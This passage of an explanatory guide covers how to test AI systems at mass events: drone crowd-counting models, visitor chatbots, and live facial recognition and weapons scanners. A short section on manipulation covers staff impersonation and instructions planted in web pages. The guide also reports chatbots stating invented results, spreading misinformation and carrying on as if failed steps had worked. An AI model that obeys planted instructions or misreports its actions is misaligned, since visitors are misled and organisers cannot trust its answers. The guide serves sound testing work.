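The most detailed test of this kind for mass events appears in *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale*, the August 2026 paper whose congestion alarm gave only seconds of warning. Its three authors, based in Riyadh, were preparing for the 2034 World Cup in Saudi Arabia. They mainly asked how well software can count people in drone video when the images are worse than those it was trained on, and whether it can correct itself during the event.

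The tests used 750 frames of drone video and CSRNet, a standard counting model that estimates the number of people in each part of a picture and adds up the estimates. Noise, motion blur, low light and image compression were each applied to the frames at five severities. One unadapted and three self-adapting versions of the model each ran five times at every severity of each corruption, for a total of 400 runs. Another 125 runs compared five versions on clean frames and on the four corruptions at middle severity.

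On clean frames, the unadapted model's count was off by 36.9 people on average. The error rose to 73.6 at the lowest severity of corruption and 112.0 at the highest. The lightest corruption raised the error about as much as the next four steps combined. This model's operating conditions would therefore have to be limited to nearly clean frames.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested a better-trained model on full-resolution video of new scenes, without artificial corruption, and grouped the results by the number of people in view.

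| People in the scene | Images | Average undercount, unadapted | Average undercount, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 291 | 605 | 194.7 | 98.4 |
| 129 to 291 | 591 | 170.1 | 96.2 |
| 129 or fewer | 598 | 70.3 | 8.3 |

The unadapted model's average error equals its average undercount in every band, so it almost never counted too many people.

Undercounting could seriously delay an alert. If a scene holds 400 people and the unadapted model misses 195 of them, it reports about half the true density. An alert set at four people per square metre would then trigger only when the true density reached 7.8, far above the concert's limit of six. If adaptation reduces the undercount to 98 people, the alert would trigger at 5.3, which is below the limit but uses up about two-thirds of the margin between four and six.

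Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the overall pattern of heavy undercounting is more believable than any single number. The table above implies an average unadapted error of about 145 people, but the text gives the average increase in error from moving to the new scenes as 48. In the corruption tests, the unadapted error under motion blur is 115.8 people in one place and 93.4 in another, although the unadapted model gives the same answer every time.

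### How a model adapts without correct answers

During an event, nobody has time to count heads and correct the model, so the model has to adapt using unlabelled footage. The methods in the drone study change only the model's normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, both learned from the training pictures.

A model can miss people in the dark if it still scales its signals with the average and spread from training. In an invented example, a signal that responds to heads had an average of 10 and a spread of 2 in training. A head that produced a signal of 14 was scaled to (14 − 10) / 2 = +2, which later layers classified as a person. In the dark, the same signal has an average of 5 and a spread of 1, and a head produces only 7. The training figures scale this to (7 − 10) / 2 = −1.5, and the model misses the person.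 The figures for the dark would scale it to (7 − 5) / 1 = +2, the same value as in training.

The simplest method, AdaBN, recalculates the average and spread from the incoming frames. The value for the head in the dark returns to (7 − 5) / 1 = +2, and the model detects it. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the normalisation layers' scale and offset to make the model's predictions more certain. Neither method changes the rest of the model. The risk with TENT is that the model can become more certain and still be wrong.

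The researchers also tried a rule from physics, that the number of people in an area can change only when somebody crosses its edge. If the model's counts disagreed with the movement in the video, the software treated the mismatch as an error to correct. This didn't help, and average error was 1.7 people higher than with TENT. The researchers' explanation is that a model that counts only half the people in one frame also counts only half in the next, so its counts still balance. Live checks that only compare one frame with the next would miss the same error.

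| Severity | Unadapted error | Error with TENT | Error with TENT and the physics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 37.9 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 96.1 | 56.2 | 51.9 |
| 4 | 104.9 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 112.0 | 76.7 | 66.1 |

TENT reduced the error by 35 to 41 people at every severity. This was 31–49% of the total error, which includes the 36.9 people by which the model is wrong on clean frames. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* incorrectly describes these percentages as shares of the error that the corruption caused. TENT removed about 97% of that added error at the lowest severity and 47% at the highest. Even so, the adapted model at the highest severity was slightly less accurate than the unadapted model at the lowest.

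*Point-to-Region Loss for Semi-Supervised Point-Based Crowd Counting* (2025) also supports the general idea, reporting that counting errors fell significantly when training included unlabelled pictures from the new scene. That method finishes adapting before anyone relies on the counts, so engineers can test a fixed model.

### Whether to adapt during the event

The drone study's main advice is to let the model adapt all the time. The researchers also tested a gate that switched adaptation on only when the normalisation statistics had moved far enough from their values on clean frames. It failed because the size of that shift did not match the harm to accuracy. Compression raised the shift score only from 0.0011 to 0.0014, yet it increased the error without adaptation from 36.9 people to 87.5. Low light raised the score most, to 0.043, but did the least damage of the four corruptions. With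 its threshold at 0.0022, the gate left both compression and motion blur uncorrected.

Across the five conditions, the rank correlation between the score and the share of error that adaptation could remove was only 0.20, though five points are too few to rule out a relationship. This gate is still unsuitable as a safety device, because it stayed off in two of the four conditions where adaptation was needed. The average error was 80.3 people without adaptation, 66.3 with the gate and 46.9 with constant adaptation.

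The advice is based on those averages, but one bad run does not show up in them. In one of the five repeats on clean frames, the error rose to 65.2 people with AdaBN and 64.7 with TENT, against 36.9 with no adaptation. The mean for AdaBN was still 33.8, so the other four repeats must have averaged about 26. Adaptation therefore helped in most runs but nearly doubled the error in one. The version that combined TENT with the physics rule reached 156.1 in the same repeat. The paper's claim that adaptation did no harm in any condition is true only of the typical results for each condition.

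The researchers noticed the instability. They advise against using the combined version and propose keeping the standard deviation between runs below about 12% of the mean. But AdaBN and TENT, the methods they recommend, both exceed this limit even on clean frames, the easiest condition, where the standard deviation was about 52% of the mean. Most of an event takes place in fairly good conditions, so a rare fault of this kind has many chances to appear.

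The evidence is also narrower than 525 runs suggests, because all of them used the same 750 frames and the five repeats changed only the random starting point. The paper's small error margins therefore describe how much the software varies on that footage and don't apply to other places. None of the footage came from a World Cup stadium or the Hajj. According to the abstract, the congestion alarm responded to real episodes in two clips but missed one of them.

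A cautious organiser could adapt the model on rehearsal footage, freeze it and run the frozen version on the whole test set. The model could then no longer adapt to unexpected conditions during the event. Alternatively, the organiser could run the adapted and unadapted models side by side and raise an alert if either count exceeds the limit. This requires more computing and produces more false alerts, but a bad adaptation could no longer prevent an alert about a crowd that the original model detects.

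Any test of live adaptation should include a crowd that grows denser while the light stays the same. Recalculating the averages assumes that the pictures changed but the crowd did not, so if the frames fill with people, the method could treat some of the extra signal as a change in the background and subtract it.

### Questions for a language-model assistant

A visitor assistant needs a scenario suite, which is a list of questions, each with the facts a correct answer must contain and the statements that would make an answer wrong. The questions should look like real ones, with misspelt street names, two languages in one sentence and no mention of which gate the visitor is at.

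The number of answers to test grows with the number of languages an assistant supports. According to FrancsJeux's *Olympic GPT, a promise of reliability yet to be confirmed* (2026), the assistant on the Olympic website answered fans in 12 languages during the 2026 Winter Games. A suite of 200 questions, asked eight times each in 12 languages, produces 19,200 answers. A separate assistant for the Olympic delegations supported 119 languages, according to the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, and testing it with the same suite would produce 190,400 answers.

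Few organisers can pay people to read that many answers, so a second AI system usually grades most of them, as in the tests of the New York and New Jersey concierge. Its grades also need checking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to check whether simulated customers had stuck to the facts they were given. People who reviewed 120 of these judgments mostly agreed when the judges had found no problem, but much less often when they had found one. Fluent speakers should therefore grade a sample of answers in each language and every answer about an emergency.

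Developers can also reduce how much they need to test. The chatbot for the 2025 Maha Kumbh worked in 11 languages and offered menus for common questions alongside free typing. According to Samagra's *Kumbh Sah'AI'yak* (2025), the menus reduced the number of answers that came from the language model alone. A person can check a fixed menu answer once per language, but the model can make an error each time it generates an answer.

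A model may answer from last year's gate plan, or invent an answer about something that hasn't happened. Before the match between Norway and Brazil at the 2026 World Cup started, an AI system at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase announced that Norway had won 3–2 (PYMNTS, *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn't Started*, 2026). Testers can move a gate in the official data and time how long the system takes to give the new location in each language. They can also ask for a match result before kick-off.

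Rules that differ from place to place cause similar errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. At a tournament in 16 cities, assistants could make the same mistake with bag size limits and train times. Sponsorship can also distort answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that the assistant for Frisco, a city near Dallas, directs users to Frisco even in response to some questions about the wider area. That is harmless for restaurants, but the test suite should include requests for the nearest hospital.

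Visitors will report emergencies to a chatbot if they can. At the Bengaluru victory parade, one chatbot received 41 medical complaints and 33 reports of missing people in an hour and a half, according to Roy Choudhury and colleagues. The safest correct answer is probably a fixed message that safety staff have approved, with a way to reach a person. The test should check whether the assistant recognises an emergency in every language and phrasing, including "my dad has gone grey and won't talk" as well as "heart attack".

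Laboratory tests should include questions about rumours. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published corrections. If a visitor asks whether a stand has collapsed, the assistant should rely on official information and, when it has none, say so and direct the visitor to staff.

**Manipulation.** Some users will try to get the assistant to break its rules, for example by claiming to be staff, and others may plant misleading instructions in web pages the assistant reads. The test suite should check that the assistant keeps private information private and refuses actions the user has no right to request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) included attempts to get round company policy in simulated customer service and found that the newest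 models had the fewest rule violations. The study did not cover deliberate attacks, so an organiser needs separate tests in which people try to break the assistant.

A test's answer key can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known test of customer-service assistants, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. An organiser who relies on a faulty key may spend the last week before an event trying to fix answers that were already correct.

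### Why one correct answer is not enough

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At that accuracy, New York's chatbot Libby would have got about 6,100 of its 122,000 pre-tournament queries wrong.

An AI system's failures are rarely independent when somebody repeats the same question. Two assistants might each answer 95% of a 100-question suite correctly, with one always missing the same five questions and the other making mistakes at random. If engineers ask every question eight times, the first assistant answers 95 questions correctly all eight times, and the second only about 66. A single pass gives both the same score, although they need different repairs. Developers can find and add five missing facts, but random mistakes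 have no single cause to fix. If eight visitors ask eight unrelated questions, either assistant has about a 66% chance of answering all of them correctly.

Li and colleagues tested how consistently AI agents completed 507 customer-service tasks, 104 of them involving travel bookings, by running each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent changed the right records and no others. Claude Opus 5, the best model on single attempts, succeeded 66.5% of the time and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks every time, so most of its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of single attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on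 only 11%, so a supplier who demonstrates the best of several attempts could make it look almost ready.

Changing bookings is harder than telling somebody where the toilets are, so these percentages don't predict how often a visitor assistant will be right. The relevant result is the gap between succeeding once and succeeding 20 times. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of AI agents for industrial maintenance, reports single-attempt success by default but adopts a measure that can require several attempts to all succeed, because retries are impractical in operation. Retries are also impractical for a visitor who has followed the first answer to the wrong gate.

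To estimate how often an assistant will answer the same question correctly several times in a row, engineers need to calculate the figure for each question and then average the results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate and therefore has a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row (0.7³). If an assistant always answers one question correctly and another only half the time, its overall rate is 75%, and the same formula gives 42% for three repeats. Calculating each question separately gives 100% and 12.5%, which average 56%. The separate results also show which question is unreliable.

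Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, but so do five failures, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Four successes in five score only 0.36. The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times, and found that overall reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

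They also reworded the instructions without changing the meaning and divided the new success rate by the old one, so an assistant that falls from 90% to 81% would score 0.9. Many models remained sensitive to wording, although most coped well with simulated technical faults such as timeouts. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, about 80% of the failures involved agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The results probably differ because an agent can get past a timeout by trying again but needs a new plan when a search finds nothing. Some agents carried on as if the failed step had worked. An event assistant's test suite should therefore include a train timetable search that returns no results, where the correct response is to tell the user that none were found.

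An assistant that gets a question wrong one time in ten has a 43% chance of answering it correctly eight times in a row, so eight correct answers don't prove that it handles the question reliably. Testers should repeat questions about emergencies far more often than questions about souvenirs.

### Changing the model version

A newer model can be better or worse than an older one at a particular job, so version numbers are not a reliable guide. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts, against 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. On travel bookings the gap was larger, 55.9% against 68.1%. Among Anthropic's models, the newer one did better on bookings, with Claude Opus 5 succeeding on 50.0% of attempts and the older Opus 4.6 on 21.1%.

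A new version can also score higher overall while failing questions the old one answered correctly. Suppose the old version answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in all eight attempts and the new one answers 182. The new version may have gained ten questions and lost eight. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test ignores the questions on which both versions agree and checks whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. Ten gains against eight losses could easily be due to chance. If one of the lost questions is where to find a defibrillator, the organisers should reject the new version whatever the test shows.

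The suite has to run again after any change to the model, its instructions or the documents it reads. Organisers can limit reruns by asking the supplier to keep the same model version until the event is over. Venue information will still change daily, so a short set of the most important questions should run every day. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time, because an assistant can get worse as conditions change from those in which engineers tested it.

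### Published results from event assistants

Organisers and suppliers have published plenty of usage figures, but none of the following accounts gives the share of answers that were correct. According to the White House (2026), COMPASS, an assistant for international travellers to the 2026 World Cup, answered more than 25,000 questions about entry requirements and government programmes in its first month. Alibaba Cloud, whose Qwen models run the Olympic assistants, describes them as the first system based on a large language model in Olympic history and promises real-time event information. Bruch describes a test of how many requests the Xoli system in Mexico City could handle.

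Roy Choudhury and colleagues come closest to reporting a result. Their chatbot resolved 89% of incident reports without a human operator. This figure measures how much work the chatbot saved, and a report could still count as resolved if the chatbot sent a medic to the wrong gate.

A useful publication would state how many questions the testers asked in each language, how many the assistant answered correctly every time, and which emergency questions it ever got wrong. Full Fact published its 22 questions, its model answers and its full analysis. A host city could do the same for its assistant before visitors arrive.

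## Choosing alert thresholds and proving error rates

Laboratory tests show how quickly errors grow as conditions get worse, but they don't settle what score should trigger an alert to staff or how much testing is enough to believe the resulting error rate. Live facial recognition is a good case for studying both questions, because British police forces publish counts of their alerts and an independent laboratory has tested the software on real streets.

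### From a face to an alert

Police first load a watchlist into the facial recognition system. The Metropolitan Police's list has about 17,000 people on it, and most of their photographs were taken in custody, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software converts each photograph, and each face that passes the camera, into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares each passing face with every face on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. If the highest score reaches the alert threshold, the system raises an alert. An officer reviews the match and decides whether to speak to the person, as the Metropolitan Police (2025) explained before that year's Notting Hill Carnival.

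The Metropolitan Police in London uses NEC's NeoFace software. The force typically sets the threshold at 0.64 and never below 0.6, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Each product has its own scale, and a rival product uses thresholds such as 55. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

No threshold separates correct matches from wrong ones perfectly. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. One part of the study compared about 4,000 still photographs of volunteers with 178,000 custody pictures. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, the highest score for a wrong match was 0.653. Thirteen correct matches scored lower, typically because of reflections in glasses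 or shadows over the eyes. A threshold of 0.64 would have let the wrong match through, while 0.66 would have rejected all 13 correct ones. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, so if only one of them were on a watchlist, the other would probably set off an alert at any threshold that London uses.

### What happens when the threshold moves

For the live test, 405 volunteers, most from agencies that supply film extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Police were running real operations there, so the researchers kept the volunteers off the real watchlist and saved the footage. They later compared the footage with a list that included the volunteers, to count misses, and with the 178,000 custody pictures alone, to count false alerts. Each count covers about 4,000 walks.

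| Alert threshold | Detection rate | False alerts in 4,000 walks | Expected false alerts per 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | about 46 | 65 |
| 0.58 | 88% | about 19 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 14 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | under 4 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | under 4 |

The last column is lower because a shorter watchlist gives each passer-by fewer chances to resemble someone on it. Mansfield assumes that the number of false alerts is proportional to the length of the list. On that assumption, London's current list would produce about 1.7 times as many false alerts as the column shows.

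Suppose 30,000 people pass a carnival camera and 50 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.60, the system detects about 43 of them and raises four false alerts. Lowering the threshold to 0.56 finds four or five more people on the list and adds 15 false alerts, more than three for each extra person found. Precision at 0.56 is still 71%. If only five people on the list walk past, the 0.56 threshold gives about five correct alerts and 20 false ones, and precision drops to 19%.

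The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When cameras are used to find wanted people, a false alert can lead police to stop an innocent person, while a miss leaves the situation as it would have been without the camera, which is a reason to set a high threshold. In crowd monitoring, a miss is far worse than a false alert, so the threshold should be as low as possible without producing more alerts than operators have time to check.

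Face-detection settings also affect the balance between detections and false alerts. The software has to find a face before it can compare it, and it skips faces that are too small or turned too far away. When the researchers relaxed some of these limits for the London cameras, the detection rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and false alerts rose from 10 to 12. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 instead would have raised the detection rate less and produced about 19 false alerts. Engineers should therefore try adjusting the face-detection settings before changing the threshold. Finding more faces gives the servers more work, however, and the researchers could relax the limits only as far as the servers could keep up.

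A carnival would probably be harder than these tests. With the relaxed settings, detection was 91% when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the system recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the view. The researchers took the watchlist photographs within a day or two of the walks and asked volunteers not to look down at their phones. Compressing the saved video may have lowered the scores a little, but most differences from real use made the test easier.

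In Cardiff, the cameras broke down when the temperature reached 33°C. Police replaced them with a single camera and skipped the usual set-up to save time. The new camera captured smaller faces at worse angles, and detection was significantly lower until the researchers changed the settings during their later analysis. Police on the street could easily have missed this drop in detection.

### How many trials are enough

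The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

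Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

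For the concert in the earlier example, the organisers considered a detection rate of 97.5%. To prove that rate, the system would have to detect 119 episodes of crowding without a miss, which would take about six concerts with 20 episodes each.

Short tests also often fail good systems. A longer test that allows one miss can reduce this without making it much easier for poor systems to pass. A system that misses only 1% of cases has a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. If the testers run 93 trials and allow one miss, its chance of passing rises to 76%. A system that misses 5% of cases has about a one in 20 chance of passing either test.

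Testers should fix the numbers of trials and permitted failures in advance. If a supplier may repeat a failed 59-trial test, a system with a 5% miss rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Similarly, if engineers choose a threshold because it gave no false alerts in a test, that test can't prove that the false alert rate is low. They need fresh footage to check it.

### Why frames are not independent trials

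When engineers estimate how often crowd-monitoring software raises false alerts, the number of different scenes is a better count of trials than the number of frames, because frames of one place in one kind of light tend to share their errors. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 90,000 frames in an hour. If the software raises no false alert in that time and each frame counts as a trial, the rule of three would put the false alert rate below 1 in 30,000. But if no banner that resembles a dense crowd appeared during that hour, engineers still don't know how the software would react to one.

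Repeated walks by the same person have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the rival product on the 2022 footage. At a threshold of 55, the product detected volunteers on 89.3% of walks and raised seven false alerts, all from three people. Volunteers typically walked past ten times, and somebody who resembles a stranger's photograph on the first walk is likely to resemble it on later ones.

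The detection rate has a published standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but 3,988 independent walks would have given about 0.5. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, the walks gave only as much precision as about 1,200 independent ones. The same calculation for false alerts gives about 1,000.

If NeoFace's results were similarly clustered, its 4,000 walks without a false alert at a threshold of 0.64 would put the upper limit on the false alert rate at 0.3% instead of 0.075%. Both limits apply to the very large test watchlist. For a list of 10,000, they would be about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 24,000, respectively. Because results can cluster, a test that needs 59 independent walks should use 59 different people, spread over the cameras and hours of the event. It should also include trials in different weather. The 2022 study had none in the rain because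 all five days were bright and sunny.

Corsight's software did somewhat better than NeoFace on this footage. With no false alerts, Corsight detected 83% of volunteers and NeoFace detected 79%. With two false alerts each, they detected 87% and 82%. Using the same footage for both makes this comparison fairer than one based on the suppliers' brochures, but NeoFace's relaxed face-detection settings might have closed part of the gap.

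### What London's counts prove

Real operations provide far more faces than a test can. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarises the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, when the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is 3.2 false alerts per million faces.

With only ten false alerts, chance could have changed the count considerably. If false alerts occur independently, the 95% interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4, or a rate of 1.5 to 5.8 per million. Three other British operations had only one false alert each, and their intervals are much wider.

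| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5–5.8 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.05–12 |
| London railway stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.05–11 |
| Greater Manchester | over 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.03–5.6 |

The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) gives the final count for the station trial, which still ended without an arrest. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports Greater Manchester's single error, at the Manchester Marathon. The intervals overlap too much for any of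 these forces to claim a lower false alert rate than the others.

In London, 10 of the 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025 were false, or 0.5%. In 2020 the share was 87.5%, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The improvement is too large to be luck. Precision in the recent period was therefore about 99.5%, provided that officers classified the alerts correctly, and they can't always be certain. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists one of eight alerts in Hammersmith on 8 January as true but unconfirmed.

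The officer's check is much weaker evidence of safety than the software's low false alert rate. Of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, officers stopped six and spoke to each for less than five minutes. The other four walked on, and the force's summary doesn't explain whether officers rejected those matches or never reached the people. In an earlier case in February 2024, officers held the anti-knife-crime activist Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents.

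These counts don't measure how often the system missed someone on the watchlist. A system with a 79% detection rate would produce the year's 2,067 correct alerts if people on the watchlist walked past about 2,600 times, and it would miss them about 550 times. A system that caught only half would produce the same number of correct alerts from about 4,100 passes.

To measure misses, the police need people whose presence they already know about. A force could send volunteers past the cameras during a real operation, save the video and run it against a test watchlist afterwards, as Mansfield did. It could then publish a detection rate for that location and crowd.

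### Notting Hill Carnival

Live facial recognition has been used at the Carnival for longer than at any other mass event in Britain. Trials there in 2016 and 2017 flagged 102 innocent people, according to Digital Watch's *Police scan faces amid safety concerns at carnival*. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of NeoFace had a detection rate of about 72% and produced about one false alert per 1,000 people, even with a watchlist of only 2,000 to 4,000.

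In 2025 the police used cameras at two places on the approaches and got 97 alerts and 61 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests*. For 2026 the force planned more cameras, on the approaches and at the event, and the totals rose to 214 alerts and 121 arrests. Extra cameras could explain the whole increase, so it isn't evidence that the software became better at finding people. The share of alerts that ended in an arrest fell from 63% to 57%.

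Neither year's statement gives the number of false alerts or faces scanned, but the 2026 figures allow a rough check. Officers arrested 121 people and stopped 86 registered sex offenders, and the Metropolitan Police says seven of those offenders were among the arrests. The two groups so account for at most 200 of the 214 alerts. The remaining 14 or more may have been false, or may have been correct alerts about people whom officers released or couldn't find. If exactly 14 alerts were false, precision was 93%. Even if all 214 were correct, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.4% on the false share.

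The force already records the number of faces seen and false alerts for its ordinary operations, and publishing both figures for the Carnival would answer the question. Greater Manchester Police did announce that its cameras made no misidentifications at the Manchester Caribbean Carnival in August 2026. But there were only 34 alerts, so that result is consistent with up to about 8% of alerts being false.

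### The dispute over bias

The Metropolitan Police cites Mansfield's study on bias as well as overall accuracy, saying it found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the force's thresholds. Pete Fussey, a University of Essex sociologist who co-wrote an independent review of the force's early trials, disputes this. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, he objects that the conclusion depends on just seven false matches and that the study didn't assess false matches at 0.64, the setting the force uses.

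Mansfield did run the video at a threshold of 0.64 and got no false alerts for any group, so the second objection is wrong as it stands. But a test with no false alerts can't show whether the false alert rate is equal across groups. Black volunteers made about 1,160 of the walks and white volunteers about 1,800. Suppose the actual false alert rate against the test watchlist were 0.1% for black people and 0.01% for white people. A test of this size would still give no false alerts in either group about 26% of the time, and more often when the same people walk past repeatedly.

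The seven matches come from the 0.60 setting, where 12 false alerts involved seven volunteers. Four were Asian, three were black and none was white. Mansfield reports that this imbalance was not statistically significant. However, 170 of the 405 volunteers were white, and a cruder calculation gives only about a 2% chance that none of the seven would be white if everyone were equally prone to a false alert. That comparison is weaker evidence because it was chosen after the result was known, but Fussey is right that seven people are too few to show that false alerts are balanced across ethnic groups.

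At a threshold of 0.56, false alerts involved 22 black volunteers, eight Asian and three white, a difference Mansfield found statistically significant. The Corsight test produced a similar pattern at a threshold of 50, with false alerts on 1.7% of walks by black volunteers and none by white volunteers. It used the same volunteers and custody pictures, so it is only partly new evidence. Raising the threshold makes false alerts rarer for everybody, but neither test shows that the remaining risk becomes equal across groups.

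Big Brother Watch (2023) read Mansfield's study as confirming significant race and sex biases that police can reduce through settings. The claim about race fairly describes the results at low thresholds. The claim about sex has little support, since the false alerts at a threshold of 0.56 involved 16 women and 17 men. Black women did have the lowest detection rate (83%) at a threshold of 0.60, but the difference from other groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

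The police reply that the software shows no significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or above and that real operations produce very few errors. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged in those operations were black. The force said that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant.

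Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past were black, which the published figures don't include. The table uses four different assumptions about this number. The second column gives the chance that eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people if everyone had the same risk of a false alert. The third column gives the estimated risk for a black passer-by compared with anyone else.

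| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more in ten | Estimated relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% | 16 times | 3–155 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 9 times | 2–90 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times | 1.2–58 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times | 0.8–39 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance unless nearly half of the passers-by were black. South West Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger black population than the London average, but this falls far short of showing that half of all passers-by were black. The force may have made a different comparison, for example with the people who set off correct alerts. Ten cases can reveal a large imbalance, but the intervals are too wide to show how large it is.

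They don't show the cause either. The software may give higher scores to wrong matches between black faces, as the results at low thresholds suggest. The watchlist may also contain many black people, which would give a black passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch blames both the technology and the choice of watchlist. A force could separate the two effects by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimating that of the crowd from a sample of video.

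Before an event, police could also run the volunteers' photographs against a particular watchlist to see which groups it would wrongly match, as Mansfield suggests. London's police draw up each list no more than 24 hours ahead, so they would have to automate the check and run it overnight.

### Weapons scanners and queues

Walk-through weapons scanners have a sensitivity setting that works like an alert threshold. A more sensitive scanner misses fewer weapons but stops more people for umbrellas and laptops, and every stop takes up a guard's time.

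Suppose 900 visitors an hour arrive at a lane with one guard, who can do 120 searches an hour at 30 seconds each. If the scanner flags 5% of visitors, the guard makes 45 searches an hour and the lane keeps moving. If it flags 20%, 180 visitors an hour need searching, so the lane can admit only 600 and the queue grows by 300 an hour. At 50%, the lane admits only 240. A long queue pushing towards a gate is a crowd hazard, so staff will feel pressure to lower the sensitivity just when the most people are arriving. Organisers should agree the lowest permitted sensitivity beforehand and provide enough guards for the searches it produces.

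In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Evolv, alleging that the company had advertised, without adequate evidence, that its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. One incident in the complaint shows the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. A student carried a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and stabbed another student. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement banned unsupported claims about the scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts. Because the case concerned advertising, it did not establish how often the scanners miss a weapon.

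Earlier in 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners in the subway. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms. The false alarm rate was about 4%, and roughly one alarm in 11 was correct. As with face recognition in London, the number of misses is unknown. The London police used knife arches at the Carnival in 2025 but published no separate results for them.

It is hard to find independent results from after the settlement that give both error rates at the same setting, although the test is simple. Testers would carry each type of weapon that matters through the scanner at least 59 times without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%. They would use different people and vary the walking speed and where the weapon is hidden. A handgun and a ceramic knife need separate trials, because detecting one doesn't show that the scanner can detect the other. Ordinary visitors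 would then walk through at the same setting so that the testers could count false alarms. If the settings could differ, a supplier could measure misses at high sensitivity and false alarms at low sensitivity, and advertise two good figures that the scanner never achieves together.

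## Preparing the fallback and rehearsing failure

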